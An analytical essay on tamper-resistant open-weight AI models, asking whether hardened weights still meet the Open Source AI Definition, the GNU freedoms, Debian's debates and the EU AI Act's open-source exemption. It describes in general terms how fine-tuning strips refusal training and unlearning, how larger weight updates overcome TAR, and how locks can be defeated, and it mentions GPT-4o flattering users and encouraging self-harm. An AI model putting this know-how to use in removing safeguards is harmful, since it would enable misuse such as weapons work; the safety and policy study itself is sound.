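# Tamper-resistant AI models and the open-source freedoms to study and modify

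## Open weights, safeguards that resist removal, and the four freedoms

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the past few years, some developers have tried to build open-weight models with safeguards that survive later retraining. For example, a language model might still lack knowledge of biological weapons after a user trains it on virology papers. Such a tamper-resistant model can be called a "hardened model". Open-source software is based on the older idea that anyone who receives a program may study it and change it for any purpose. A developer can publish a hardened model under an ordinary open-source licence, which allows every modification even though the model's parameters make some modifications difficult. It is unclear whether such a model should still be called "open".

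### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text (a "token"). Engineers write the layout of this calculation, called the architecture, and training produces the weights, which are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines a model as the architecture, the parameters and the code for running them, and uses "weights" for the learned parameters alone.

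Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, a computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, works out which way to move every weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of fairly small models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each.

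Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a finished model with a much smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own discharge summaries, at a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The same code will lower the model's error on instructions for making a nerve agent if the dataset contains those instead.

### Why ordinary safeguards come off

Developers put safeguards either around a model or into its weights. A filter that screens questions and answers is a safeguard around the model, and it works well when the developer runs the model on its own servers. But someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable.

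Safeguards inside the weights take more effort to remove, though usually not much more. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests. Another is "unlearning", which is meant to suppress knowledge the model has already learned. Both tend to leave the underlying capability in place. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 passage quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, described what fine-tuning usually adds as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain intact, so that a little more fine-tuning revives them. If they are right, the attacker has an easier job than the developer had, because the attacker only needs to disrupt the wrapper and doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

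According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a user can undo current protective fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of training examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) cites work that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the suppressed subject. A user can therefore remove a safeguard by accident while teaching the model something harmless. Many users do so deliberately, and Casper and colleagues point to thousands of "uncensored" copies of open-weight models with the refusals removed.

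A developer cannot repair any of this after releasing a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because the copies are on other people's machines. That model had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights at release.

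### Three ways to harden a model

Hardening is an attempt to make that protection last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks on its weights. The definition has two further conditions. The attacker's computing budget must be well below the cost of training a model from scratch, because anyone who can afford that has no need to attack. The model must also remain useful, since overwriting its weights with random noise would make it safe but worthless. Resistance is a matter of degree, and researchers usually report it as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defender can only make removal more expensive. They warn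 that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes of computing and tens of dollars. Suitable training data might be harder to obtain than computing time, but they regard that as an open question.

The most direct method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology relevant to weapons. A keyword search flagged any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, and in the milder version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than one per cent of the computing needed for training. A model trained on the filtered data hasn't learned the subject, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning rather than just remove a safeguard. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat text. However, if a user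 pastes a relevant scientific paper into the prompt, the model can still use it to answer. Filtering also seems to suit broad fields of knowledge better than behaviours such as refusing rude requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

A developer can instead take a model that already has a safeguard and train it against simulated attacks. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, was an influential early version for language models. It begins with an ordinary, removable safeguard. The training program then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for several steps on dangerous material. It measures how much of the dangerous knowledge has returned and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would achieve less. A second term in the objective keeps the model's behaviour and internal activity on harmless text close to what they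 were. The program repeats this with many simulated attacks. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to hundreds of steps across as many as 26 kinds of attack, some of which were not used in training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later showed, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, that larger weight updates could overcome the protection much faster. When they fine-tuned a TAR-protected model of eight billion parameters with small updates, it scored 31 per cent on a four-choice biology test after 510 steps, not far above guessing. With updates ten times as large, it reached 64 per cent in about 66 steps. TAR is now dated, but the line of work continues. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies the related problem of whether fresh data can teach a released model one designated capability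 when the developer has prepared the weights against it.

Global locks hinder fine-tuning for any purpose, rather than only on a particular subject. They change the weights or the architecture so that the model answers much as before but fine-tuning becomes slow or unstable. Rosati and colleagues built one such lock, SpecDef, and Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) built another at Apple, described in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. The Apple lock hinders fine-tuning on every malicious dataset, but the researchers acknowledge that it hinders harmless fine-tuning too. Their stated concern is "unauthorized uses", which extends beyond weapons and could include a competitor's product. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows enough about a lock like theirs can still restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger.

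Data filtering and TAR aim at domain-limited resistance. They are meant to block learning in one area while leaving the model able to learn harmless tasks about as quickly as an ordinary model does. A global lock gives up trainability by design. This difference probably matters more for openness than any difference in technique, because a lock would hinder even the hospital training a model on its discharge summaries, whereas a filter should not affect that work if it functions as intended.

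These safeguards are still immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary by AI researchers from several countries, reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams test it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar assessment of unlearning and a more optimistic one of filtering. Developers are trying to make models more resistant, which would take away more of users' freedom to modify them, although resistance this weak arguably takes little away from anyone.

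### Where the four freedoms come from

In the 1950s, computer users could generally read the source code of their programs, and developers worked on it together. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, trace the free software movement to the 1980s, when companies had begun to sell programs without the code and some programmers objected. The movement's central document, the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, lists four freedoms for users: to run the program for any purpose, to study how it works and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The numbering starts at zero because there were only three freedoms around 1990, and when the drafters realised that the freedom to run the program had to come first, they numbered it 0 to avoid renumbering the rest.

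The term "open source" came later than "free software". A group chose it at a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape had announced that it would release its source code. Christine Peterson suggested the term, and the group wanted a label that would appeal to businesses and sound less political than "free software". According to the Open Source Initiative's own history (2006), Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the organisation later that month. It made its Open Source Definition by revising guidelines that Perens had drafted for Debian, a volunteer-run operating system. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten criteria for a program's distribution terms rather than listing freedoms, so it works mostly as a test for licences.

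The free software and open source movements accept nearly the same programs for different reasons. Free software is about who controls the user's computing, while open source recommends a way of working that companies can also profit from. A tamper-resistant model might trouble free software advocates because the developer's decision still binds the user, and open source advocates because it makes it harder for people to improve each other's work.

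The 1998 text was awkward to apply to AI because nobody writes a model's weights the way a programmer writes code. In 2022 the Open Source Initiative's board concluded that simply translating the text would not be enough, but that AI needed at least the same essential freedoms. After a long public consultation, the Open Source Initiative (2024) announced version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. The definition explicitly lists the four freedoms in the form that most discussions of AI now use: to use, study, modify and share the system. A footnote credits them to the free software list.

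### Open-weight and open-source

Most open-weight models are not open-source AI. To meet the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition, a developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition calls these the "preferred form for modification", meaning the materials a developer would choose to work from when changing the system. Developers may keep the data themselves private in some cases, which has drawn criticism from people who wanted more disclosure. An open-weight release may contain only the trained parameters. The Initiative says that these alone let people fine-tune and adapt a model but do not support the full set of freedoms.

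An open-source licence on the weights does not by itself make a model open source. The French company Mistral has released weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially. *Open source AI is a lie but it doesn't have to be*, a forum essay, argues that those models are still not open source because Mistral withheld other materials that describe them. Companies that use the term loosely have been accused of "open-washing".

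### Permission and ability

Suppose a developer hardens an eight-billion-parameter language model against learning about biological weapons and releases it under Apache 2.0. A hospital fine-tunes it on discharge summaries and finds nothing unusual. Another user trains it on papers about making viruses more transmissible, and after a day of computing it has learned far less than an ordinary model would have, even though the license gives both users the same permission. A vaccine laboratory's work falls somewhere between these two cases, so how well it can fine-tune the model depends on how closely the resistance is confined to biological weapons.

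The second user has legal permission to modify the model but lacks, to some degree, the practical ability to do so. In the more familiar reverse case, a developer publishes an ordinary model under a licence that forbids work on weapons, but nothing in the weights prevents anyone from training the model for that work. As Sakamoto and colleagues observe, a licence offers legal protection but no technical enforcement. A developer who wants to prevent people from using a model for bioweapons can write the restriction into the licence, which the Open Source Definition rules out, or harden the weights, which enforces the restriction technically without changing the licence. A test based only on licence terms would reject the restrictive licence but accept the hardened model.

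The free software movement has faced a similar problem before. Some manufacturers sold devices containing free programs whose code anyone could change, but the devices blocked the changed versions from running. The GNU Project decided that this freedom was a pretence, and that people must be able to exercise the freedom to change a program in practice.

That precedent does not settle the case of the eight-billion-parameter model, because people's practical ability to make modifications has always varied. Fine-tuning takes hardware, data and some skill, which no licence has ever guaranteed. A model trained only on tax law would also be slow to learn virology, but nobody would accuse its developer of locking it. The hardened model differs in that someone made it slow to learn on purpose. How much that purpose should count is less clear than it first seems, particularly when the method was data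 filtering, because a developer who leaves out virology for safety could publish the same weights as one who leaves it out to save money.

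## What the open-source definitions say about weights that resist change

The wording of the definitions partly determines how much a developer's purpose should count and how much difficulty a user must accept. The three main definitions are the Open Source AI Definition of 2024, the older Open Source Definition and the GNU Project's Free Software Definition. None of them mentions tamper resistance, so applying them to the eight-billion-parameter model hardened against biological weapons takes some interpretation. The method of hardening also matters, because a model hardened one way can satisfy a clause that a model hardened another way fails. The developer might have filtered the training data, trained a finished model against simulated attacks as TAR does, or added a global lock.

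In the case considered here, the developer has released the model under Apache 2.0, with its training code and a full description of its data, so only the hardening could disqualify it as open-source AI.

### The Open Source AI Definition

Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system is one made available "under terms and in a way" that grant the four freedoms. Apache 2.0 satisfies the requirement on terms. The words "in a way" presumably add a further requirement, and the sentences that follow suggest it is that users get the preferred form for modification. A developer who grants every permission but withholds the training code therefore hasn't released the system in the required way. The example model qualifies under that reading. A broader reading would cover anything about a release that stops people from using their permission, including weights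 that someone has deliberately made hard to train. But the phrase is weak support for such a broad requirement, and the summary on the landing page, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, mentions only the terms.

The example model satisfies the freedoms to use, study and share. Anyone may run it for any purpose and pass on copies, changed or not. Anyone can also inspect its weights, though they are barely legible, like those of any other model. Researchers sometimes study a model by fine-tuning it to see what it has retained, and hardening would hinder this, but the definition requires only that people can study how the system works and inspect its components.

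It is harder to judge whether a hardened model grants the freedom to modify. The final definition lets users modify the system "for any purpose, including to change its output", wording that participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa drafted in 2023. It makes no exception for dangerous purposes, so the user who trains the model on papers about viral transmissibility has this freedom as much as the hospital does. Hardening is meant to stop some of the model's outputs from changing. The freedoms also apply to the "discrete elements" of a system, so it is not enough for users to be free to alter everything except the weights, for example by attaching a search tool that feeds the model virology papers. The wording doesn't settle whether granting a freedom only means giving permission, in which case the model meets the definition, or whether people must also be able to make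 the change in practice, in which case the model fails for that purpose to the extent that the hardening works.

On paper, the example model can meet the definition's requirements for components. The data information has to cover filtering methods, and the code has to specify fully how the developer filtered the data and trained the model. A developer who filtered out virology must therefore publish the blocklist and the classifier, and one who used TAR must publish the program that simulates the attacks. Anyone with enough computing power could then repeat the training with the filter switched off and produce a model without that safeguard. For the parameters, the final weights seem to suffice. The definition mentions checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, only as something that the parameters "might include". A developer who used TAR could apparently keep the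 pre-hardening weights private and still comply with the letter of the definition.

Two passages in the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* seem to favour the developer. In one, the Initiative says it will validate only legal documents and will not review individual AI systems. Its reason is practical. According to its board report, most of the volunteers who tried to check 13 systems against drafts of the definition in 2024 could not finish because they could not find the documentation. Measuring how quickly each model learns virology would be far more work. But the Initiative's decision about what to inspect does not change what its definition requires. It doesn't review ordinary software projects either, and a program with obfuscated source code still fails the Open Source Definition.

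The other passage explains why the definition omits safety. The Initiative says the definition does not prevent developers from following principles of responsible development. A developer might cite this to defend hardening, but it probably does not support that defence, because keeping a dangerous model private can also be responsible, and nobody thinks that makes the model open source.

The Initiative also explains in the same answers that supplying the preferred form gives everyone the "same rights and ability to fork" as the original developers. (To fork a project is to copy it and develop the copy separately.) This standard covers ability as well as permission, but it requires only that users have the same ability as the developer, however hard the work is. The filtered model meets the standard because its developer has no other version of the weights and would also have to retrain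 from the beginning to get a model that had learned virology. A developer who used TAR and kept the pre-hardening weights has an ability that users lack.

### Deliberately obfuscated source code

People mostly apply the older Open Source Definition to licences. A reply in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Draft v.0.0.8 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* described the working rule that software counts as open source if it ships with an approved licence. It also conceded that reviewing licences would not be enough for machine learning, where a system has many separate components. Criterion 3 of the older definition requires the licence to allow modifications and derived works. This criterion applies only to the licence's terms, so Apache 2.0 satisfies it however hard the weights are to modify.

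Under Criterion 2, the developer must supply source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and may not deliberately obfuscate it. Obfuscation usually starts from readable code. In a payroll program, for example, a tool might replace the name "overtime_rate" with a meaningless string and tangle the order of the steps, without changing the wages the program calculates. The developer then publishes the scrambled version under a generous licence and keeps the readable one.

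The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains the ban on obfuscated source code by saying that the purpose is to make evolution easy, so "we require that modification be made easy". Taken alone, that sentence would exclude any hardened model. But the annotations are expressly not part of the definition, and ease can't be a general requirement, because plenty of programs accepted as open source are badly written, undocumented and very hard to change.

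A global lock resembles obfuscation most closely, because the published version gives much the same answers as the original but is harder to change. TAR resembles it nearly as closely. Criterion 2 also excludes "intermediate forms" such as the output of a preprocessor, and TAR-hardened weights are arguably output of this kind. A developer who wanted to improve the model would presumably go back to the ordinary weights, change them, and harden the result again.

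The analogy is weaker in another respect, since obfuscation makes code harder to understand, and nobody could read the original weights anyway. Hardened weights are still a complete list of numbers that anyone can copy and do arithmetic on, but the user loses the easy way of changing them. This loss matters because easy fine-tuning is a large part of the case for treating weights as source code. A reader of the news site LWN, writing as kleptog in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), defended weights on the ground that a compiled program is good only for running, whereas a model's weights contain everything there is about the model. Hardening makes weights somewhat more like a compiled program, because they become harder to modify.

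Data filtering hardly fits the analogy, because the developer has no other version of the weights in reserve. The developer may hold the documents that the filter removed, but anyone with the filter code and a list of the sources can collect most of them.

Under criterion 2, the filtered model passes, while a TAR model or a locked one fails if the developer holds back the ordinary weights. Publishing those weights would satisfy the criterion but would also give everyone a model that is easier to misuse. Deleting them might not satisfy it, because the criterion refers to the form in which a programmer *would* modify the program, and a programmer would still prefer the ordinary weights even if no copy survived. This all assumes that weights can count as source code under the older definition, an assumption the Initiative was unwilling to make when it wrote a separate definition for AI.

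### Locked devices and the freedom to change a program

The GNU Project defines source code as the form of a program that its developer changes when developing it. A compiled binary under a free licence doesn't count as source code unless its developer always maintains it by patching it directly and has nothing better to work from. A developer who deleted the ordinary weights and from then on worked only on the hardened ones would seem to fall within that exception. The hardened model would then meet the GNU Project's definition, even though it might fail the Initiative's criterion 2.

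However, the GNU Project does not consider supplying source code sufficient if a device blocks modified versions. TiVo, a digital video recorder, ran the free Linux kernel. The company published the kernel's source code as the licence required, but the machine checked a digital signature when it started and would not run a version changed by anyone else. Free software advocates named the practice "tivoization", and the Free Software Definition now has a clause against it. According to the GNU Project's *Free Software Movement*, whether a program is free depends "mainly" on its licence, and the two other things that can make it nonfree are missing source code and hardware that blocks modified versions.

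The Free Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the definition, also responded through its main licence. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, published in 2007, requires anyone who supplies a consumer device containing covered programs to include the keys and instructions that users need to install a changed version. The requirement does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install changed software on the device, as with a program in read-only memory. That exception resembles the Initiative's standard of equal ability. In both cases, the objection is to the maker keeping a power that the user lacks. It would therefore apply to a developer who hardens a model and privately keeps the trainable version, but probably not to one who filtered the training data.

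A hardened model differs from a TiVo in that any suitable computer will run any altered copy of it. The user can change every weight but has no easy way to make the particular change they want. The tivoization clause, as worded, covers products that block modified versions from running, so the example model does not violate it. The reason behind the clause, that the freedom to modify has to be practical, applies more broadly. It would count heavily against a global lock, which hinders even the hospital's training, and less against a model that is slow to learn one subject.

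The definition's treatment of annoying programs is a bigger problem for the developer. A program may arbitrarily reject meaningful inputs, or even fail every time, without infringing the freedom to run it. The GNU Project accepts this because users can remove the "arbitrary nuisance code" and share the result. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse to discuss viruses can still be free software, because users can remove the refusals. Hardening is meant to prevent that removal, so the example model qualifies only if users can still undo what the developer did.

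Under the GNU Project's free software definition, a program is also not free if the right to modify it is limited, in substance, to changes that someone else considers an improvement. Domain-limited resistance comes close to being a technical version of this limit, because the developer has judged that training on clinical notes is acceptable and training on virus enhancement is not, and has built that judgement into the weights. The example model passes the rule as worded, because Apache 2.0 leaves the *right* to modify intact, and a note in the revision history confirms that the rule is about limits on the right. But the words "in substance" are a reason to look beyond the licence. When the GNU Project judges licences, it considers the spirit of its criteria as well as the exact words. If it judged weights in the same way, an opponent of hardening would most naturally cite this rule.

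### How much difficulty is unreasonable

In *What Free Software Means*, an early draft from 2007, Alexandre Oliva proposed that software is free for a particular user if that user can exercise all four freedoms without unreasonable difficulty or the risk of unreasonable penalties. Under this test, it matters little whether a contract, a court order or a technical measure gets in the way.

One example in the draft comes close to describing some hardened models. Oliva counts a program as non-free if it contains features that disable it when someone modifies it, and those features are unreasonably hard to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues found something similar in TAR. When the method kept dangerous knowledge suppressed after an attack, the model also did badly on harmless subjects, which was not true of many of the comparison methods. They warn that harmless users must keep blocked material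 out of their training data or end up with a model that performs poorly. The hospital could perhaps screen its discharge summaries, but the vaccine laboratory can't do the same because most of its data is about virology.

Under Oliva's draft, software may remain free when the developer withholds permission in some narrow cases, provided that users still have broad ways to exercise the freedoms. But software is non-free if users are prohibited from modifying it to do a certain technical job. These two passages are hard to reconcile. A model hardened against weapons-related biology could fall under either, depending on whether the blocked subject counts as a narrow case or a technical job. Since the test is relative to the user, the same model can also be free software for the hospital and non-free for the vaccine laboratory, so a single label would not describe both situations accurately.

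Whether a model is unreasonably difficult to modify also depends on how well the hardening works. Most current safeguards are easy to remove, and Casper and colleagues report that models hardened to withstand several rounds of fine-tuning usually lose a good deal of general knowledge and fluency. If a user can restore a capability in an afternoon, it is hard to call the difficulty unreasonable. Many of today's models might therefore pass Oliva's test because their safeguards are weak, and the same release would be less free with a better safeguard.

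### Debian's unfinished debate

Debian's developers, whose guidelines Perens revised to make the Open Source Definition, have publicly debated what counts as source for ordinary model weights. The answer also largely determines how the open-source definitions apply to tamper-resistant weights.

In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a project-wide vote on how the guidelines apply to AI models. Eight developers seconded the proposal, which is recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025). Under it, a model released under a free licence without its original training data or program would not comply, and Debian could not include the model in "main", the section of its archive for free software. The example model would fail this standard if its developer kept any of the original data private, whether or not anyone had hardened the model.

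Debian already ships some weights that would fail the proposed requirement for source code. In *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025) quotes Russ Allbery, who used to maintain Debian's GNU Backgammon package. Allbery acknowledged that the weights of the neural network that plays the game have no source code in the proposed sense. He admitted he had given this little thought while maintaining the package, which predates the current interest in language models.

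Allbery (2025), in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, argued that weights are sufficient for some, but not all, of the modifications people want to make. Allbery held that source must show how a program came to be as it is and should provide more than a theoretically equal footing with the developer. Sam Hartman, in a message quoted in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), would instead expect to distribute a classifier as free software by including the scripts and whatever training data were still at hand. A developer who had destroyed a model's ordinary weights might satisfy Hartman's standard by handing over everything that remained, but under Allbery's, having destroyed the better materials would not excuse their absence.

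Allbery also described the principle that people may put advertising into free software and everyone else may take it out. A safeguard against bioweapons is much more valuable than an advertisement, but the principle has never depended on the value of what the developer added. If it applies to models, a developer may add any safeguard but should not harden the model to prevent others from removing it.

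Zhou (2025) raised a similar worry about hidden behaviour in *withdrawing Proposal A*. Zhou planned to implant a backdoor in a toy model on a Raspberry Pi and asked how anyone would repair it by editing the matrices, if these were supposedly the preferred form for modification. In practice a user would probably try fine-tuning, but hardening could make that repair more difficult too. A user without the training data may also struggle to check that the advertised safeguard is the only behaviour that resists change.

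The project never voted on these proposals. Zhou withdrew his in May 2025, calling the community "underprepared", and Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew a rival option on 8 May so that Debian would not hold a vote before it was ready. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that developers did vote on language models in August 2026, but the eight options concerned whether contributors may use AI tools when working on Debian. "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won, beating "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. It holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit and leaves existing policy on software freedom unchanged. Debian still has no formal position on whether a model without its training data is free software, or on whether a hardened model is.

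### Whether hardened weights comply

The argument that hardened weights comply starts from what open source has guaranteed in practice, which is legal permission to change a program and the materials to do so. It has never guaranteed that the change a particular user wants will be easy, or that the program is a good starting point for it. A developer may write a text editor whose design makes it nearly useless as a spreadsheet, and people who want a spreadsheet may rewrite it or start again. The owner of a hardened model likewise has full permission to change it and, under the Open Source AI Definition, the code to train a different one.

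Any rule not based on the licence would need a threshold. Someone would have to decide how many extra training steps make a model closed, on which subjects and against what baseline, and the answer would change whenever somebody published a better attack. A test based on the developer's motive would be no easier to apply, because identical weights could pass or fail depending on why the developer filtered the training data. Anyone can read a licence, and it stays the same after release.

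The opposing argument is that a freedom nobody can exercise is not one of the four freedoms. Both traditions already accept that a good licence is not always enough. The Open Source Definition bans obfuscated source code even when its licence is perfect, and the GNU Project refuses to call the software on a locked device free even when the source code is. The drafters ruled out these obstacles because someone had put them there to control what others did with their copies, which is also the purpose of hardening. They did so even though it could be objected that modification is always hard and that a determined expert could get round the obstacles. "For any purpose" would mean very little if a developer could list the unacceptable purposes and enforce the list in the weights, where users cannot negotiate over it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models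 on their own machines, describes members who already judge openness by how much freedom a model gives them, whatever its licence says.

The spreadsheet comparison works well for data filtering, because the developer of a filtered model has left something out, much as the author of the text editor did, and has no version that is easier to modify to withhold. It works badly for a global lock, because the developer had a trainable model and worked to make it less trainable. For TAR, the argument that the model complies is weakest when the developer keeps the ordinary weights, because users then lack materials that the developer would plainly prefer to work from. A threshold is hard to set, but that mostly matters in close cases. Even without an exact number of steps, it is clear that users who can't fine-tune a model on discharge summaries have lost most of what people mean by the freedom to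 modify it.

### No ruling so far

Neither the Open Source Initiative nor the Free Software Foundation appears to have ruled on tamper-resistant weights. The Open Source Initiative's board report lists objections to the Open Source AI Definition about training data, reproducibility and how the Initiative ran the consultation. The Initiative's AI committee was to suggest revisions to the definition every quarter, so the question could still come up.

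The Free Software Foundation has not finished its criteria for machine learning. In their February 2025 presentation, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, its executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, called them a work in progress with no deadline. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) relays the Foundation's April 2026 condemnation of "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid certain uses. This judgement about licence terms may suggest some hostility to restrictions by other means, but it does not establish what the Foundation would decide about a model with an unrestricted licence and weights that resist change.

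In the presentation, Kooyman and Siewicz say that training data should be free and that users need to be able to retrain a model both from scratch and incrementally. If the Foundation adopts both conditions, a hardened model released with all its data and code would meet the requirement for retraining from scratch, because users could train their own version without the hardening. They would have to pay for all of the training, however, and the model's resistance to incremental training would remain a separate problem.

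## How licences and European law treat limits on modifying a model

Whether a developer forbids weapons work in a licence or hardens the weights against it matters under European Union law as well as under the open-source definitions. The law requires less paperwork from the developers of some open-source models, provided that people may modify those models.

### Licences that forbid uses or users

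Criterion 5 of the Open Source Definition forbids a licence from discriminating against any person or group. Criterion 6 forbids it from restricting use of the program in a particular field, and the Open Source Initiative gives bans on business use and genetic research as examples. A licence that barred work on dangerous pathogens would also fail criterion 6, which has no exception for dangerous fields.

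The Initiative's published reasons are fairly practical. Criterion 5 is meant to draw contributors from as many groups as possible, and criterion 6 mainly to prevent "license traps" that keep companies from using open source commercially. A ban on building biological weapons might not drive away any contributor that open source projects would want, but programs often combine code from hundreds of authors. If each author could attach a list of forbidden uses, anyone combining the code would have to obey all the lists at once.

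Some countries, including the United States, restrict the export of certain software. According to the Open Source Initiative, an open-source licence may warn users about these laws and remind them to obey, but it may not include the restrictions as licence terms. By the same logic, a developer could add a warning about weapons law to a model's licence and leave enforcement to governments.

"Responsible AI" licences grant wide permission to use, change and share a model but forbid listed uses, and they usually require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. Criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition excludes these licences however sensible the restrictions are, and the Free Software Foundation also rejects them. Many developers use custom terms anyway. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that leading models still come with "community" or "open-weight"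 licences that do not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard, and that there is no settled view of how open-source principles apply to weights.

### Putting the limit in the weights instead

A developer who releases a model under Apache 2.0 but hardens it against a particular change has decided that users should not make that change, just as a developer who bans the change in the licence has.

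The ban mostly restrains people who intend to obey it. Someone building a weapon is already prepared to commit a serious crime, so a copyright licence is unlikely to stop them. To enforce the ban, the developer would have to learn of the breach, find the person and win in court, probably after the damage was done. Hardening needs no court and affects every copy, including one on an anonymous user's computer abroad. This makes it the better safety measure if it works, but it also leaves fewer options for people with good reasons to modify the model. A user who thinks a licence term does not cover their work can go ahead and defend that view if the developer sues, but a legal argument will not help if hardening makes their fine-tuning fail.

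A licence can also distinguish between purposes, forbidding weapons work but permitting vaccine research even if both involve training on the same papers. Resistance in the weights depends on the training data, so a vaccine laboratory and a weapon builder who use the same data will have the same difficulty. A licensor can grant the laboratory an exception in a short letter. To do the same, a developer who hardened the model with TAR would have to hand over the ordinary weights, which someone might then leak, and a developer who filtered the training data has no such weights to hand over.

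In other respects, hardening a model is a milder restriction than banning modification in its licence. Retraining the Apache-licensed model does not breach its licence, so a researcher may look for weaknesses in the safeguard, publish them and share the retrained copy. Once one person has shared a copy without the safeguard, everyone else can lawfully download it. A licence ban would still apply to the next user, however many people had already ignored it.

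Whether hardening differs in principle from a use restriction depends on why one objects to use restrictions. One objection is that developers should not choose users' purposes. This applies at least as strongly to hardening, because users cannot simply disobey it as they could a licence term. Another is that use restrictions create legal traps, but a hardened model under Apache 2.0 does not contain one. The Initiative's stated reasons are mostly about such traps, and criteria 5 and 6 both begin with "The license must not", so the hardened model passes them. Its users could still complain that the developer has got round the criteria. The Initiative does object to "closing up software by indirect means" in its note on criterion 7, although its example, a non-disclosure agreement, is another legal document.

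### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the European market, even free of charge. It lifts some of these duties if the developer releases the model under a "free and open-source licence". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats a complaint that the Act never defines such a licence. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

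Small hardened models may not need the exemption. The Commission's working test for a general-purpose model is that it can generate language, or images or video from text, and that its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training data. By that estimate, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues took about 2.3 × 10²² operations (6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion), which is below the threshold. An eight-billion-parameter model passes the threshold after about two trillion tokens. With ten trillion tokens, the total would be 4.8 × 10²³ and the duties would apply. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which rules out the exemption, but an eight-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach that level.

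To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must use a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and may not charge for any of this. Unlike the Open Source AI Definition, the exemption does not require developers to release training code or detailed information about the data. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) criticises the Act for missing the chance to demand transparency about datasets. A developer who filtered virology out of the training data could apparently qualify while keeping the filter private, but would still have to publish a summary of the training content.

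### Whether hardening restricts the right to modify

No authority appears to have ruled on how these conditions apply to a hardened model. Any answer therefore depends on interpreting their wording, which a court could read differently.

In paragraph 78 of the guidelines, the Commission says that a licence is not free and open-source if any one of the four rights is missing. Paragraph 81 describes modification as anyone's right to alter the model freely, "without any payment requirements or other restrictions". The example model passes if "other restrictions" means restrictions in the licence. There is good support for that reading. Paragraph 81 is under the heading "Conditions on the licence", and paragraph 77 defines a licence as a grant of permissions under specified terms. The disqualifying restrictions in paragraph 83 are also all licence terms, such as a limit to research use or a duty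 to obtain another licence above a certain number of monthly users. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* also presents the requirements as conditions that the licence must meet.

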